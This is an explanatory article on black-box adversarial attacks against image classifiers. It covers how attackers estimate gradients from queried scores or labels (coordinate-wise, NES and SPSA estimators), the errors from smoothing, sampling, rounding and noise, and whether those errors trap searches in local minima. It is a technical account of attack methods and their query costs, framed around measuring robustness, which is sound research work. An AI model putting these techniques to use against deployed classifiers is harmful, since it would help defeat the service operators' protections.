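# Gradient estimation in black-box adversarial attacks, and whether noisy estimates trap the search in local minima

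## Attacking a classifier with nothing but queries

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which changes mislead it most. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so must find those changes by trial. In gradient estimation, a common way to do this, the attacker nudges the image in many random directions, records how the outputs change, estimates which direction lowers the classifier's confidence fastest, and steps that way. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, trace the approach to a 2017 attack that outperformed the older method of training a substitute network and attacking that instead.

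More queries usually let an attack succeed with a smaller change to the image, but not always. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) moved a picture of a dog as close as possible to a picture of a car while a small image classifier still returned the label "dog". Two attacks built on gradient estimation, HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT, stopped getting closer, even with a budget of 100,000 queries, double the 50,000 of the main experiments. In results like these, the edges of the starting picture can stay visible on top of the other one.

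The team blamed a combination of local minima (points where every small change makes things worse) and noise in the estimated gradient. That diagnosis still shapes new attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a recent method, TtBA, that uses a curvature check meant to get it out of local optima. Researchers disagree about whether noise is what stops the search, partly because a search can stop for several unrelated reasons that look the same from outside.

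### What the attacker can see

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the true gradient. A score-based attacker sees the probability or score that the model returns for each class. A label-only attacker, also called decision-based or hard-label, sees only the predicted class. Real services can fall between these levels, for instance by returning scores for only the top few classes.

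An attack needs many more queries when the classifier reveals less of its output. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked one classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at three levels of access. Their attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should output (an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class). With all the probabilities visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

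The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit. Money, time and the risk of detection limit it. According to Ilyas and colleagues, one commercial image filter charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions in 2018, so a million queries cost about $2,400. Chen and colleagues mention a cap of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's vision service. At that rate, 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours. They add that an operator can flag a customer who submits thousands of nearly identical pictures.

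Attackers now need far fewer queries. *SurFree* (2020) reported that no label-only paper had yet published ImageNet results with fewer than a thousand queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares label-only attacks at query budgets from 500 to 5,000.

### Two things to minimise

Attackers pursue one of two objectives, and being stuck means something different under each.

With scores available, the attacker can fix how far the image may move and try to change the classifier's decision within that limit. Write $x_0$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct class and $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$. The task is then

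$$\min_x \; L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon .$$

$L$ is the margin loss, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the correct class scores 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the margin is 0.50. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero and fails if the query budget runs out while the margin is still positive.

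A label-only attacker cannot see the margin, only whether it has changed sign. The usual answer is to begin with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, called the starting image, and shrink its distance from the original:

$$\min_x \; \|x - x_0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) \neq y ,$$

where $C(x)$ is the predicted class. A targeted attack requires $C(x) = t$ for a chosen class $t$. The distance is the distortion, here the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Such an attack holds a misclassified image from the beginning, so it never fails outright. It just comes to rest at a distortion too large to be of use. Vo and colleagues call a pair of original and starting image a hard case when the attack is still above a set distortion at the end of its budget.

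A targeted attack is hard to carry out without a starting image from the intended class. Yuan and colleagues followed straight paths away from an original image, changing every pixel by the same amount and taking each pixel's direction, up or down, from a second image. On ImageNet, these paths reached the intended class 10.1% of the time when the second image came from that class, but only 0.5% of the time when it came from an unrelated class.

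### Going downhill

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of an objective $f$ lists how fast $f$ changes with each coordinate of the input. Gradient descent repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \, \nabla f(x_k),$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Under a distance limit a step may leave the allowed region, so projected gradient descent then moves the result to the nearest allowed point:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta \, \nabla f(x_k)\big).$$

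For an L2 limit, the projection $\Pi$ shrinks the total change until its length is $\varepsilon$. For a limit on each pixel, it clips each pixel separately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use a version that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better.

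Ilyas and colleagues keep this procedure but replace the true gradient with an estimate. If each estimate takes $N$ queries, a limit of $Q$ queries allows $Q/N$ steps. Ten thousand queries allow 200 steps at 50 queries each, or 20 steps at 500. So the attacker has to trade the number of steps against the accuracy of their directions, and much of the later disagreement is about how to balance the two. Attackers can also avoid gradients altogether by using random search, which tries a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches to score-based attacks.

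### Different reasons for stopping

Vo and colleagues draw the decision boundary of a toy classifier with the polynomial

$$h(z) = (z-2)(z-1)^2(z+1)^3 .$$

If we instead minimise $h$ over the single number $z$, the search can get stuck in nearly every possible way. The slope of $h$ is $(z-1)(z+1)^2(6z^2-11z+1)$, which is zero at $z = -1$, about 0.10, 1 and about 1.74.

The lowest point of $h$ is at $z = 1.74$, where $h$ is about −2.93. There is also a local minimum at 0.10, where $h$ is about −2.05, lower than at all nearby points but higher than at 1.74. A hump at $z = 1$ separates the two valleys. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which exact descent reaches it. With small enough steps, any start between −1 and 1 leads to 0.10 and any start beyond 1 leads to 1.74. An attacker at 0.10 would not be helped by a better gradient estimate, because the true gradient there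 is zero. A new starting point would help, as would a jump of at least 1.4, the distance to the nearest lower point in the other valley.

A saddle point needs a second coordinate. Adding $w^2$ to $h$ creates a saddle point at $z = 1$, $w = 0$, where the slope is zero but the function rises along $w$ and falls along $z$. Exact descent that lands precisely on this point stays there, but almost any small push along $z$ sets it moving again.

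The objective $h$ has a plateau around $z = -1$, where it hardly changes. It falls by only 0.024 between −1.1 and −0.9, compared with 0.63 between −0.5 and −0.3. The plateau is not a minimum, because $h$ keeps falling to the right, but a search can stall there, which means it halts where the true slope is not zero but is too small for the estimate to detect. For example, an attacker might read $h$ at 0.01 on either side of the current point, from a system that rounds its answers to two decimals. At $z = -0.5$ the readings are −0.67 and −0.73, which give the correct slope of −3.0. At −0.95 the true slope is about −0.08, but both readings round to zero, so the estimate is zero too. Repeating the same two queries would not change it. Reading $h$ at 0.2 on either side gives the right direction, but overstates the slope more than fivefold.

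Misdirection is a step in the wrong direction caused by error in the estimate. At $z = 1.05$, the slope descends to the right, toward the deeper valley. Readings at 1.04 and 1.06 differ by less than 0.02, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions can reverse the sign of the estimated slope. If the search moves 0.1 at a time, it then lands at 0.95, on the other side of the hump, where even perfect gradients lead to the shallow valley. The attack ends in a real local minimum, but it got there because of noise. More accurate estimates would have prevented the wrong step, but they can't undo it once the search has crossed the hump. The same error at 0.95 could also have carried the search the other way, into the deeper valley's basin.

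Published explanations often don't distinguish these cases. Vo and colleagues conjecture that in hard cases the gradients are generally small and that this leads to a local optimum, but gradients are also small on a plateau. Theory doesn't separate the cases either. Even with the true gradient, Chen and colleagues prove only that their method converges to a stationary point, where the slope along the boundary is zero, and this could also be a saddle point.

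A local minimum also isn't necessarily a bad one. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They were increasing the training loss, so the relevant points are local maxima. They found many, about as far apart as random points would be, but the final loss values were tightly clustered. The experiment used exact gradients and a fixed distance limit, so the result may not carry over to a label-only attack that shrinks the distortion.

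### Why a stuck attack matters to defenders

Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness, and both objectives also serve as measures of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness either as the worst loss within a fixed distance or as the average (or median) smallest distortion that causes an error. Researchers usually can't compute either quantity exactly, so they use the result of the best available attack as an estimate. If the attack stops early, the model looks more robust than it is. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) raises the same problem with label-only attacks that settle on a poor solution, which "cannot really reflect the robustness of the targeted model".

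Fu and colleagues, for example, tested a defence called AAA, which alters the returned scores, but not the predicted class, so that an attack's progress looks like failure. The defended model kept 61.7% accuracy under a standard score-based attack. They then changed the attack to switch between minimising and maximising the observed loss whenever it stopped improving, and accuracy fell to 41.5%. The defended model was the same in both tests, so about 20 points of its apparent robustness were due to the weakness of the first attack.

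Evaluators commonly look for five warning signs that a defence merely hides its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample showing that a defence can pass this test and still hide its gradients.

An attack may also stop because there are few adversarial examples to find. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the BASES attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.08% of images, but fooled a version trained on adversarial examples on only 2.56%, even after the query budget was quadrupled. A shortage of queries is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a different attack might have done better.

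Researchers disagree about what stops these attacks and what to do about it. Vo and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues hold that the search gets trapped in local minima, and Vo and colleagues add that noisy estimates mislead it near these minima. Others think that a rough gradient is good enough to make progress and that the limit is the number of queries. A third view, shared by *SurFree*, is that estimating the gradient wastes queries, and that every query should instead test a candidate image. Still others argue that random errors help the search escape shallow minima, and that the smoothing in gradient estimates does too. Liu and Chen explain in *Zeroth-Order Optimization and Its Application to Adversarial Machine Learning* that estimating a gradient from random directions produces this smoothing automatically.

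## Estimating a gradient from scores, and the errors it contains

An attacker who sees scores can measure how steeply they change with one pixel by submitting the image twice, once with the pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker. The slope is the difference between the scores divided by the difference in brightness. Score-based gradient estimates all consist of such measurements, but they differ in which directions the attacker tries and how the attacker combines the results. Below, $f$ is the objective the attacker computes from the scores (for instance, the margin loss), $g$ is its true gradient at the current image $x$, and $\hat g$ is an estimate of $g$.

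### One coordinate at a time

*ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth-order optimisation, describes an attack that measures each coordinate separately:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+\mu b_i) - f(x-\mu b_i)}{2\mu},$$

where $b_i$ is a change of size 1 in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The trial step $\mu$, also known as the smoothing radius for reasons that will become clear, was 0.0001 in all the experiments.

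Estimating each slope takes two queries. An image of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours has $d$ = 268,203 coordinates, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. According to *ZOO*, one query to a classifier for images of this size can take tens of milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single gradient would take about three hours, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients.

The attack therefore estimates only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those coordinates. For large images, it can also search over a coarse pattern, such as 32 × 32 × 3, and enlarge it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

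On small images this worked almost as well as having the true gradient. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack succeeded every time with an average distortion of 1.496, compared with 1.481 for the white-box attack that *ZOO* imitates. On ImageNet it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images with an average distortion of 1.199, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.373. Errors in the slopes can't fully explain that gap, because the black-box attack also searched a much smaller space of changes.

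### Random directions

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues changes every pixel at once. It draws a direction $u$, a list of $d$ independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and submits $x + \mu u$ and $x - \mu u$. The difference between the two values of $f$, divided by $2\mu$, is approximately $u \cdot g$, the slope of $f$ along $u$.

This is a single number, and the attacker wants $d$ of them. The trick is to multiply it by $u$. Coordinate $i$ of the result is

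$$u_i\,(u_1 g_1 + u_2 g_2 + \dots + u_d g_d).$$

The product $u_i u_j$ averages zero when $i$ and $j$ differ, and $u_i^2$ averages one, so only $g_i$ survives the averaging. With $q$ directions the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\mu u_k) - f(x-\mu u_k)}{2\mu}\,u_k .$$

The estimate takes $2q$ queries, whatever the size of the image. Ilyas and colleagues took the method from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisers that sample points around the current one and shift towards the better samples. Their whole targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate for a 299 × 299 image.

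Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is older. James Spall published it in 1992 as a general optimisation method. It draws a direction $\Delta$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, each with probability one half, and estimates

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+\mu\Delta) - f(x-\mu\Delta)}{2\mu\,\Delta_i}.$$

Dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it, so the SPSA formula is the NES formula for one direction, with random signs in place of normally distributed numbers. The coordinates of a single SPSA estimate differ only in sign.

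### Why the estimate belongs to a smoothed function

Averaging over infinitely many random directions would not give $g$ exactly. It would give the gradient of a blurred version of the objective,

$$f_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\mu u)],$$

which replaces the value at each point with an average over a cloud of nearby points.

To see this, write $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ for the probability density of the sampled image $\theta = x + \mu u$. Moving $x$ moves the cloud, so the gradient of the average is the integral of $f(\theta)\,\nabla_x \pi(\theta \mid x)$. Ilyas and colleagues rewrite $\nabla_x \pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla_x \log \pi$, which turns the integral back into an average over samples. For a normal distribution $\nabla_x \log \pi = (\theta - x)/\mu^2 = u/\mu$, and therefore

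$$\nabla f_\mu(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\mu u)\,u].$$

The identity holds for every $\mu$. Since $-u$ is as likely as $u$, $-f(x-\mu u)\,u/\mu$ has the same average, and averaging the two expressions gives the paired formula above. Ilyas and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased, which is true for the gradient of $f_\mu$. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* that such methods approximate the gradient of this smoothed function, not that of $f$.

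One query per direction is enough in principle, because $f(x+\mu u)\,u/\mu$ has the right average. But Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the variance of this estimate grows without bound as $\mu$ goes to zero. If the score is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.001, each sample contains the term $500u$, which averages to zero but scatters every coordinate by about 500. Subtracting $f(x)$ from $f(x+\mu u)$ removes that term without changing the average, as does subtracting $f(x-\mu u)$ and halving the result.

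The gap between $\nabla f_\mu$ and $g$ depends on how the function's curvature varies, and it is zero where the curvature is constant. For example, $z^2$ has constant curvature, and smoothing it gives $z^2 + \mu^2$, which has the same slope as $z^2$ at every point. The curvature of $z^3$ varies, and smoothing it gives $z^3 + 3\mu^2 z$, whose slope at zero is $3\mu^2$ rather than zero.

The bias also has a general bound. Let $L$ be the curvature limit, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. The gradient at $x + \mu u$ differs from the gradient at $x$ by at most $L\mu\|u\|$, and the average length of $u$ is at most $\sqrt d$. *ZOAF* (2026), a paper on circuit design, uses this argument to bound the bias by $L\mu\sqrt d$. *ENGINE* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, extends the bound to directions with more spread along some axes than others. *ZIVR* (2026) gives a bound half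 as large, $L\mu\sqrt d/2$, for coordinate-wise differences.

For the 299 × 299 image, the factor $\sqrt d$ is about 518, so a smoothing radius of 0.001 puts the trial images about 0.52 away from $x$.

### How far a sampled estimate points from the true gradient

The estimate also varies around its average because it uses a limited number of directions. The size of this sampling error is simple to calculate if $f$ is linear near $x$, because each measured slope is then exactly $u \cdot g$.

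Turn the coordinate axes until one of them points along $g$. Normal random vectors look the same from every angle, so this changes nothing about the directions. Call $a$ the entry of $u$ on that axis. The measured slope is $a\|g\|$ and the estimate from one direction is $a\|g\|u$. Along $g$ the estimate equals $a^2\|g\|$, which has average $\|g\|$ and variance $2\|g\|^2$. Along each of the other $d-1$ axes it is $a\|g\|$ times an unrelated normal number, which has average zero and variance $\|g\|^2$. Averaging over $q$ directions divides these variances by $q$, so

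$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2\left(1 + \frac{2}{q} + \frac{d-1}{q}\right) = \|g\|^2\,\frac{q+d+1}{q}.$$

The part of the estimate that lies along $g$ has average length $\|g\|$. Dividing this by the typical length of the whole estimate gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d+1}} .$$

*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result for directions with independent entries. The average squared error is $(d + m_4 - 2)\|g\|^2/q$, where $m_4$ is the average fourth power of an entry. Normal entries have $m_4 = 3$, which gives the $d+1$ above, and the random signs used in SPSA have $m_4 = 1$, which gives $d-1$. The choice between the two methods hardly matters for an image.

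The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the number of random directions, $q$. For the 299 × 299 image, 100 directions give a cosine of 0.019, an angle of almost 89 degrees to the true gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.1 takes about 2,700 directions, and raising it to 0.5 takes about 89,400. Using 268,203 directions takes as many queries as a coordinate-wise estimate but gives a cosine of 0.71, whereas the coordinate-wise method would reach 1 on a linear function. The random estimate is less accurate because its directions overlap. When $q$ is small, this overlap has almost no effect. For example, 100 perpendicular directions would give a cosine of $\sqrt{q/d}$, which is also 0.019.

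An attack can make progress even when its gradient estimate has a cosine of only 0.019. Ilyas and colleagues take a step by changing each pixel by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its estimated slope. If all coordinates of $g$ were equal in size, 100 directions would give the right sign for about 50.8% of them, so roughly 136,200 coordinates would move the right way and 132,000 the wrong way. The attack progresses because of this surplus of about 4,000, and it repeats the step many times with fresh directions. Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, a running average of earlier estimates, so each step benefits from directions the attacker has already queried.

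They also state that a number of directions independent of $d$ is enough to guarantee an estimate about as long as the true gradient. This can hold for the list of $q$ measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not for $\hat g$ itself, which by the formula above is about 52 times as long as $g$ when $q$ is 100. The difference in length doesn't affect their attack, because its steps use only the signs of the estimate's entries.

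Sampling error also has a helpful property. On a locally linear function,

$$\hat g \cdot g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} (u_k \cdot g)^2 ,$$

and a sum of squares is never negative. So sampling error alone never makes the estimate point uphill, a fact that Hübotter and colleagues derive in a more general form. It makes the estimate point mostly sideways. With 100 directions the search moves about 52 units sideways for every unit forward, and on a curved surface it has to keep its steps short to avoid losing more on the sideways movement than it gains.

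Berahas and colleagues want the estimate's error to be smaller than the gradient, $\|\hat g - g\| \le \theta\|g\|$ with $\theta$ below 1, because this guarantees descent and makes a standard line search (which tries different step sizes along each estimate) work. With $\theta = 0.5$, the average squared error meets that condition only at about $4d$ random directions, more than a million for this image. They conclude that random directions have no advantage over coordinate-wise differences for line-search algorithms. Attacks are far from meeting the condition, with errors 52 times the gradient, but many still succeed. This is possible because the condition is sufficient for descent but not necessary. *ZOO* already says that a successful attack usually doesn't need an accurate gradient.

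### Choosing the size of the trial step

So far we have assumed that the attacker reads $f$ exactly. Real readings contain output noise from rounding, randomness or a defence, so the trial step can be too small as well as too large. A forward difference along one coordinate, which compares $f(x+\mu)$ with $f(x)$, is enough to show this.

Because the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $f(x+\mu)$ differs from the straight-line prediction $f(x) + \mu f'(x)$ by at most $L\mu^2/2$. Dividing by $\mu$ leaves a curvature error of at most $L\mu/2$ in the estimated slope. Suppose also that each reading is off by at most $e$. Two readings can be off by $e$ in opposite directions, which puts an error of up to $2e$ into the difference and $2e/\mu$ into the slope. Altogether

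$$|\hat g - g| \;\le\; \frac{L\mu}{2} + \frac{2e}{\mu}.$$

A larger step increases the curvature error and a smaller step magnifies the output error. The sum is smallest where its derivative $L/2 - 2e/\mu^2$ is zero, at

$$\mu = 2\sqrt{e/L}.$$

At this $\mu$, the two errors are equal and the bound is $2\sqrt{eL}$. No other $\mu$ gives a smaller bound, so $2\sqrt{eL}$ acts as a noise floor.

Take a system that returns scores to three decimals, so that $e$ = 0.0005, and let $L$ be 1.

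| Trial step $\mu$ | Curvature error, up to | Output error, up to | Total, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 1.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 0.045 (best) | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.501 |

With the best step size, the attacker can be sure of the slope only to within about 0.045. If the true slope is −0.01, the estimate may be zero or have the wrong sign, even where the path ahead keeps going downhill.

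For example, a two-class classifier might give the correct class a score of 0.5302 that falls linearly by 0.01 per unit of distance, so the decision would flip after about 3 units. The best step from the table, 0.045, lowers the score to about 0.5298, but the system reports both scores as 0.530. The estimated slope is therefore zero and the attack stalls, although there is no local minimum nearby. A trial step of 0.5 would have produced readings of 0.530 and 0.525, which give exactly the right slope. The step of 0.045 is best only for the worst curvature that $L$ = 1 allows, and the score has no curvature here.

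An attacker rarely knows $e$ or $L$. Berahas and colleagues warn that a search that relies on overestimates of them will stall earlier. A bad guess does only moderate damage, though, because the best step depends on the square root of $e/L$. Overestimating $e$ a hundredfold makes the step ten times too long and the error bound about five times larger.

With $d$ coordinates, the worst-case errors combine to $\sqrt d$ times the error in one coordinate. In the analysis by Berahas and colleagues, progress is no longer guaranteed once the length of the gradient falls below $2\sqrt{dLe}/\theta$. For the 299 × 299 image and the numbers above, $2\sqrt{dLe}$ is about 23. This threshold assumes that every reading is wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction, so it limits what can be proved but is a poor prediction of where an attack will stop.

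Pairing the queries also lowers the error here. The ordinary curvature cancels in $f(x+\mu) - f(x-\mu)$, so the error from the step size depends on how fast the curvature changes. If $M$ bounds that rate, the total error is at most $M\mu^2/6 + e/\mu$, and the best step is $\sqrt[3]{3e/M}$. With $M = 1$ and scores rounded to three decimals, the best step is 0.114 and the error floor is 0.0066, about a seventh of the earlier one. Pairing requires a second query for each coordinate.

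### Rounding is not ordinary noise

If a system adds fresh random error to every answer, the attacker can submit the same image many times and average the answers. A hundred repeats cut the error to a tenth. Repeats don't help against rounding, as on the plateau of the toy function, where only a different trial image can reveal anything new.

Rounding can also happen before the classifier sees the image. In *ZOO*, the attack kept pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each pixel as $(1+\tanh w)/2$ and searching over $w$. On handwritten digits, where many pixels are pure black or white, the estimated gradients vanished. A small change in $w$ changes a pixel of value $p$ by about $2p(1-p)$ times that amount. At $p$ = 0.9999, a trial step of 0.0001 in $w$ should therefore move the pixel by about 0.00000002. In common 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about three times that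 far apart, so the pixel doesn't move at all. For digits, the attack had to drop this substitution and clip the pixels instead.

The same attack uses logarithms of the scores, because a trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class and the other scores barely change. Taking the logarithm makes small scores easier to compare, but it can't recover information lost to rounding, because it divides both the slope of a score and the error in it by the score itself. For a score of 0.002, reported to three decimals, the rounding error of 0.0005 becomes an error of about 0.25 in the logarithm.

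### What happens as the gradient shrinks

Near a minimum the gradient shrinks towards zero, and the errors respond differently.

The sampling error has an average size of $\|g\|\sqrt{(d+1)/q}$, so it shrinks along with the gradient, and the cosine formula contains only $q$ and $d$. On the bowl $f(x) = \|x\|^2/2$, paired queries measure $u \cdot g$ exactly at any distance from the bottom. An estimate from 100 directions is therefore as well aligned with the gradient a millionth of a unit from the bottom as one unit away. A search with exact readings and suitably short steps would keep descending all the way to the bottom.

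Curvature error and output noise have no such connection to the gradient. Berahas and colleagues show this in a bound on the variance of a one-sided estimate from random directions. With the symbols used here, the variance in any direction is at most

$$\frac{3}{q}\left(3\|g\|^2 + \frac{L^2\mu^2}{4}(d+2)(d+4) + \frac{4e^2}{\mu^2}\right).$$

Only the leading term contains the gradient. The middle term comes from curvature, which adds both scatter and bias, and it can be very large for images because it grows with $d^2$. The bound for paired queries has the same shape, but the output term is reduced to $e^2/\mu^2$, and the curvature term depends on $M$ and vanishes on a quadratic function. Dbouk and colleagues assume the variance is a constant plus a multiple of the squared gradient, and they describe the second part as an unavoidable consequence of estimating gradients from function values.

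Some published bounds do not show this difference. *ZOAF* bounds the variance by $G^2 d(d+2)/q$, where $G$ is the steepest slope anywhere nearby. The bound is correct, but because $G$ is fixed, a reader could wrongly conclude that sampling error stays large as the gradient shrinks. For a linear function, the bound is also about $d$ times too high.

The effect of random output noise on the cosine can be worked out in the same way as the sampling error. Let each reading contain an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference of two readings has an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, and dividing by $2\mu$ turns this into $\sigma^2/(2\mu^2)$ for each measured slope. Multiplying by $u$ spreads it over all $d$ coordinates, which gives

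$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{\,q + d + 1 + \dfrac{d\,\sigma^2}{2\mu^2\|g\|^2}\,}} .$$

The new term grows as the gradient shrinks, and exceeds the sampling error once $\|g\|$ drops below about $\sigma/(\sqrt2\,\mu)$. For the 299 × 299 image with 100 directions, $\mu$ = 0.001 and $\sigma$ = 0.0003, this threshold is 0.21.

| Length of the true gradient | Cosine with exact readings | Cosine with output noise | Chance that the noisy estimate points uphill |
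|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0193 | 0.0192 | below 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.0193 | 0.0132 | below 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.0193 | 0.0018 | 17% |
| 0.002 | 0.0193 | 0.0002 | 46% |

The noise has no visible effect in the top row, but by the bottom row the estimate is almost no better than a random guess. To restore the cosine to 0.0193 at a gradient length of 0.02, the attacker would need about 11,350 directions per estimate instead of 100. A larger trial step also helps. With $\mu$ = 0.01, the noise dominates only once the gradient length falls to 0.021, but the trial images then lie more than 5 units from $x$, and the estimate may describe a smoothed function that no longer resembles the objective near $x$.

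Sampling error from having few directions does no more harm near a local minimum than elsewhere, so it is a poor explanation for why noise would mislead score-based attacks there. The cause would have to be output noise or curvature error. These mislead the attack when the gradient is small, which also happens on plateaus and near saddle points, so a burst of bad estimates is not evidence that a minimum is close. Vo and colleagues based their diagnosis on label-only attacks, which estimate gradients from predicted labels instead of scores and have their own errors.

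### Recent attempts to build a better estimator

If the errors come from the estimator, a better design might remove them. Theorists have looked at both the variance and the bias.

*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) identifies two kinds of random directions that minimize the variance of the gradient estimate when the trial step is very small. One kind has a fixed length, like the random signs used in SPSA or points drawn evenly from a sphere. The other consists of directions along which the slope always has the same magnitude. Normally distributed directions are popular but have slightly higher variance. In the usual scaling, their variance is $(d+1)\|g\|^2$ and the minimum is $(d-1)\|g\|^2$, a difference of less than one part in 100,000 for the 299 × 299 image.

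The equal-slope directions make the estimate more precise in the coordinates where the gradient is large. Constructing them requires already knowing the gradient, so Ma and Huang substitute an estimate. They report lower error on synthetic problems and faster fine-tuning of a language model. The minimum still grows in proportion to $d$.

Hübotter and colleagues try to limit the effect of dimension by choosing directions that suit the network. They train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, and shape their random changes according to the activity they observe in each layer. A black-box attacker can't observe that activity and would need guidance from another source, such as another model.

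Dbouk and colleagues found that random-direction estimates limit the benefit of Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam adjusts the step for each coordinate according to the typical size of that coordinate's past gradients. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the average squared estimate in every coordinate is close to $\|g\|^2/q$, whatever the coordinate's true slope. Adam therefore scales the steps for all coordinates almost equally, and in their fine-tuning experiments it did no better than plain gradient descent with a well-chosen step. The attack in *ZOO* did benefit from Adam, but it measured coordinates separately, so each estimate contained information about its own pixel.

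Others have tackled the bias. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show that an estimator can have no bias at all, even though it never uses an infinitely small step. Take a shrinking sequence of trial steps $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ and let $D_n$ be the slope measured along a direction with step $\mu_n$. The true slope is the limit of these measurements, which one can write as a starting value plus an endless series of corrections:

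$$D_1 + (D_2 - D_1) + (D_3 - D_2) + \dots$$

Instead of computing them all, the method picks one correction at random, number $n$ with probability $p_n$, and returns

$$D_1 + \frac{D_{n+1} - D_n}{p_n}.$$

Dividing by $p_n$ compensates for how rarely each correction is drawn, so the average is exactly the true slope. The full version needs four queries. Ma and Huang prove that the best probabilities are $p_n = (\mu_n - \mu_{n+1})/\mu_1$. On a quadratic function, $D_n$ exceeds the true slope by an amount proportional to $\mu_n$, so with these probabilities every correction divided by its probability is the same number, and the method returns the exact slope on every draw.

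With two, three or four queries per estimate, the variance is on the order of $d\|g\|^2 + d^3\mu^2$. The first term is the usual sampling error, so removing the bias does not reduce the number of directions needed. A single-query version can have infinite variance. With the same number of queries, the three-query version outperformed standard estimators on two synthetic losses with up to 4,096 dimensions, and several versions sped up the fine-tuning of a language model. Ma and Huang did not test any version on attacks.

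These results assume exact readings, and Ma and Huang warn that small steps amplify noise. If each reading has an independent random error of fixed size, the variance of this design includes the sum of $1/(p_n\mu_n^2)$ over all $n$. Both $p_n$ and $\mu_n$ go to zero, so the sum is infinite for any choice of steps and probabilities. The method also fails with rounded scores. A rounded score has zero slope everywhere except where it jumps from one value to the next, so an unbiased estimator returns zero on average. An ordinary estimator with a large enough trial step spans several jumps and recovers the slope of the underlying score.

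## Estimating a gradient when only the label is returned

A label-only attacker has no scores to compare. If a classifier labels an image "dog", it will almost certainly give slightly brighter and darker copies the same label, so the measured slope is zero. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface between images with different labels. It has no slope there either, because the change is abrupt.

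The attacker learns almost nothing from small trial steps unless the boundary is close. If the boundary is flat and the attacker adds a normally distributed change $\mu u$ to the image, the image moves towards the boundary by $\mu$ times a standard normal number. From a distance of $5\mu$, only about one trial image in 3.5 million crosses the boundary. Label-only attacks therefore have to search in a narrow region around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out.

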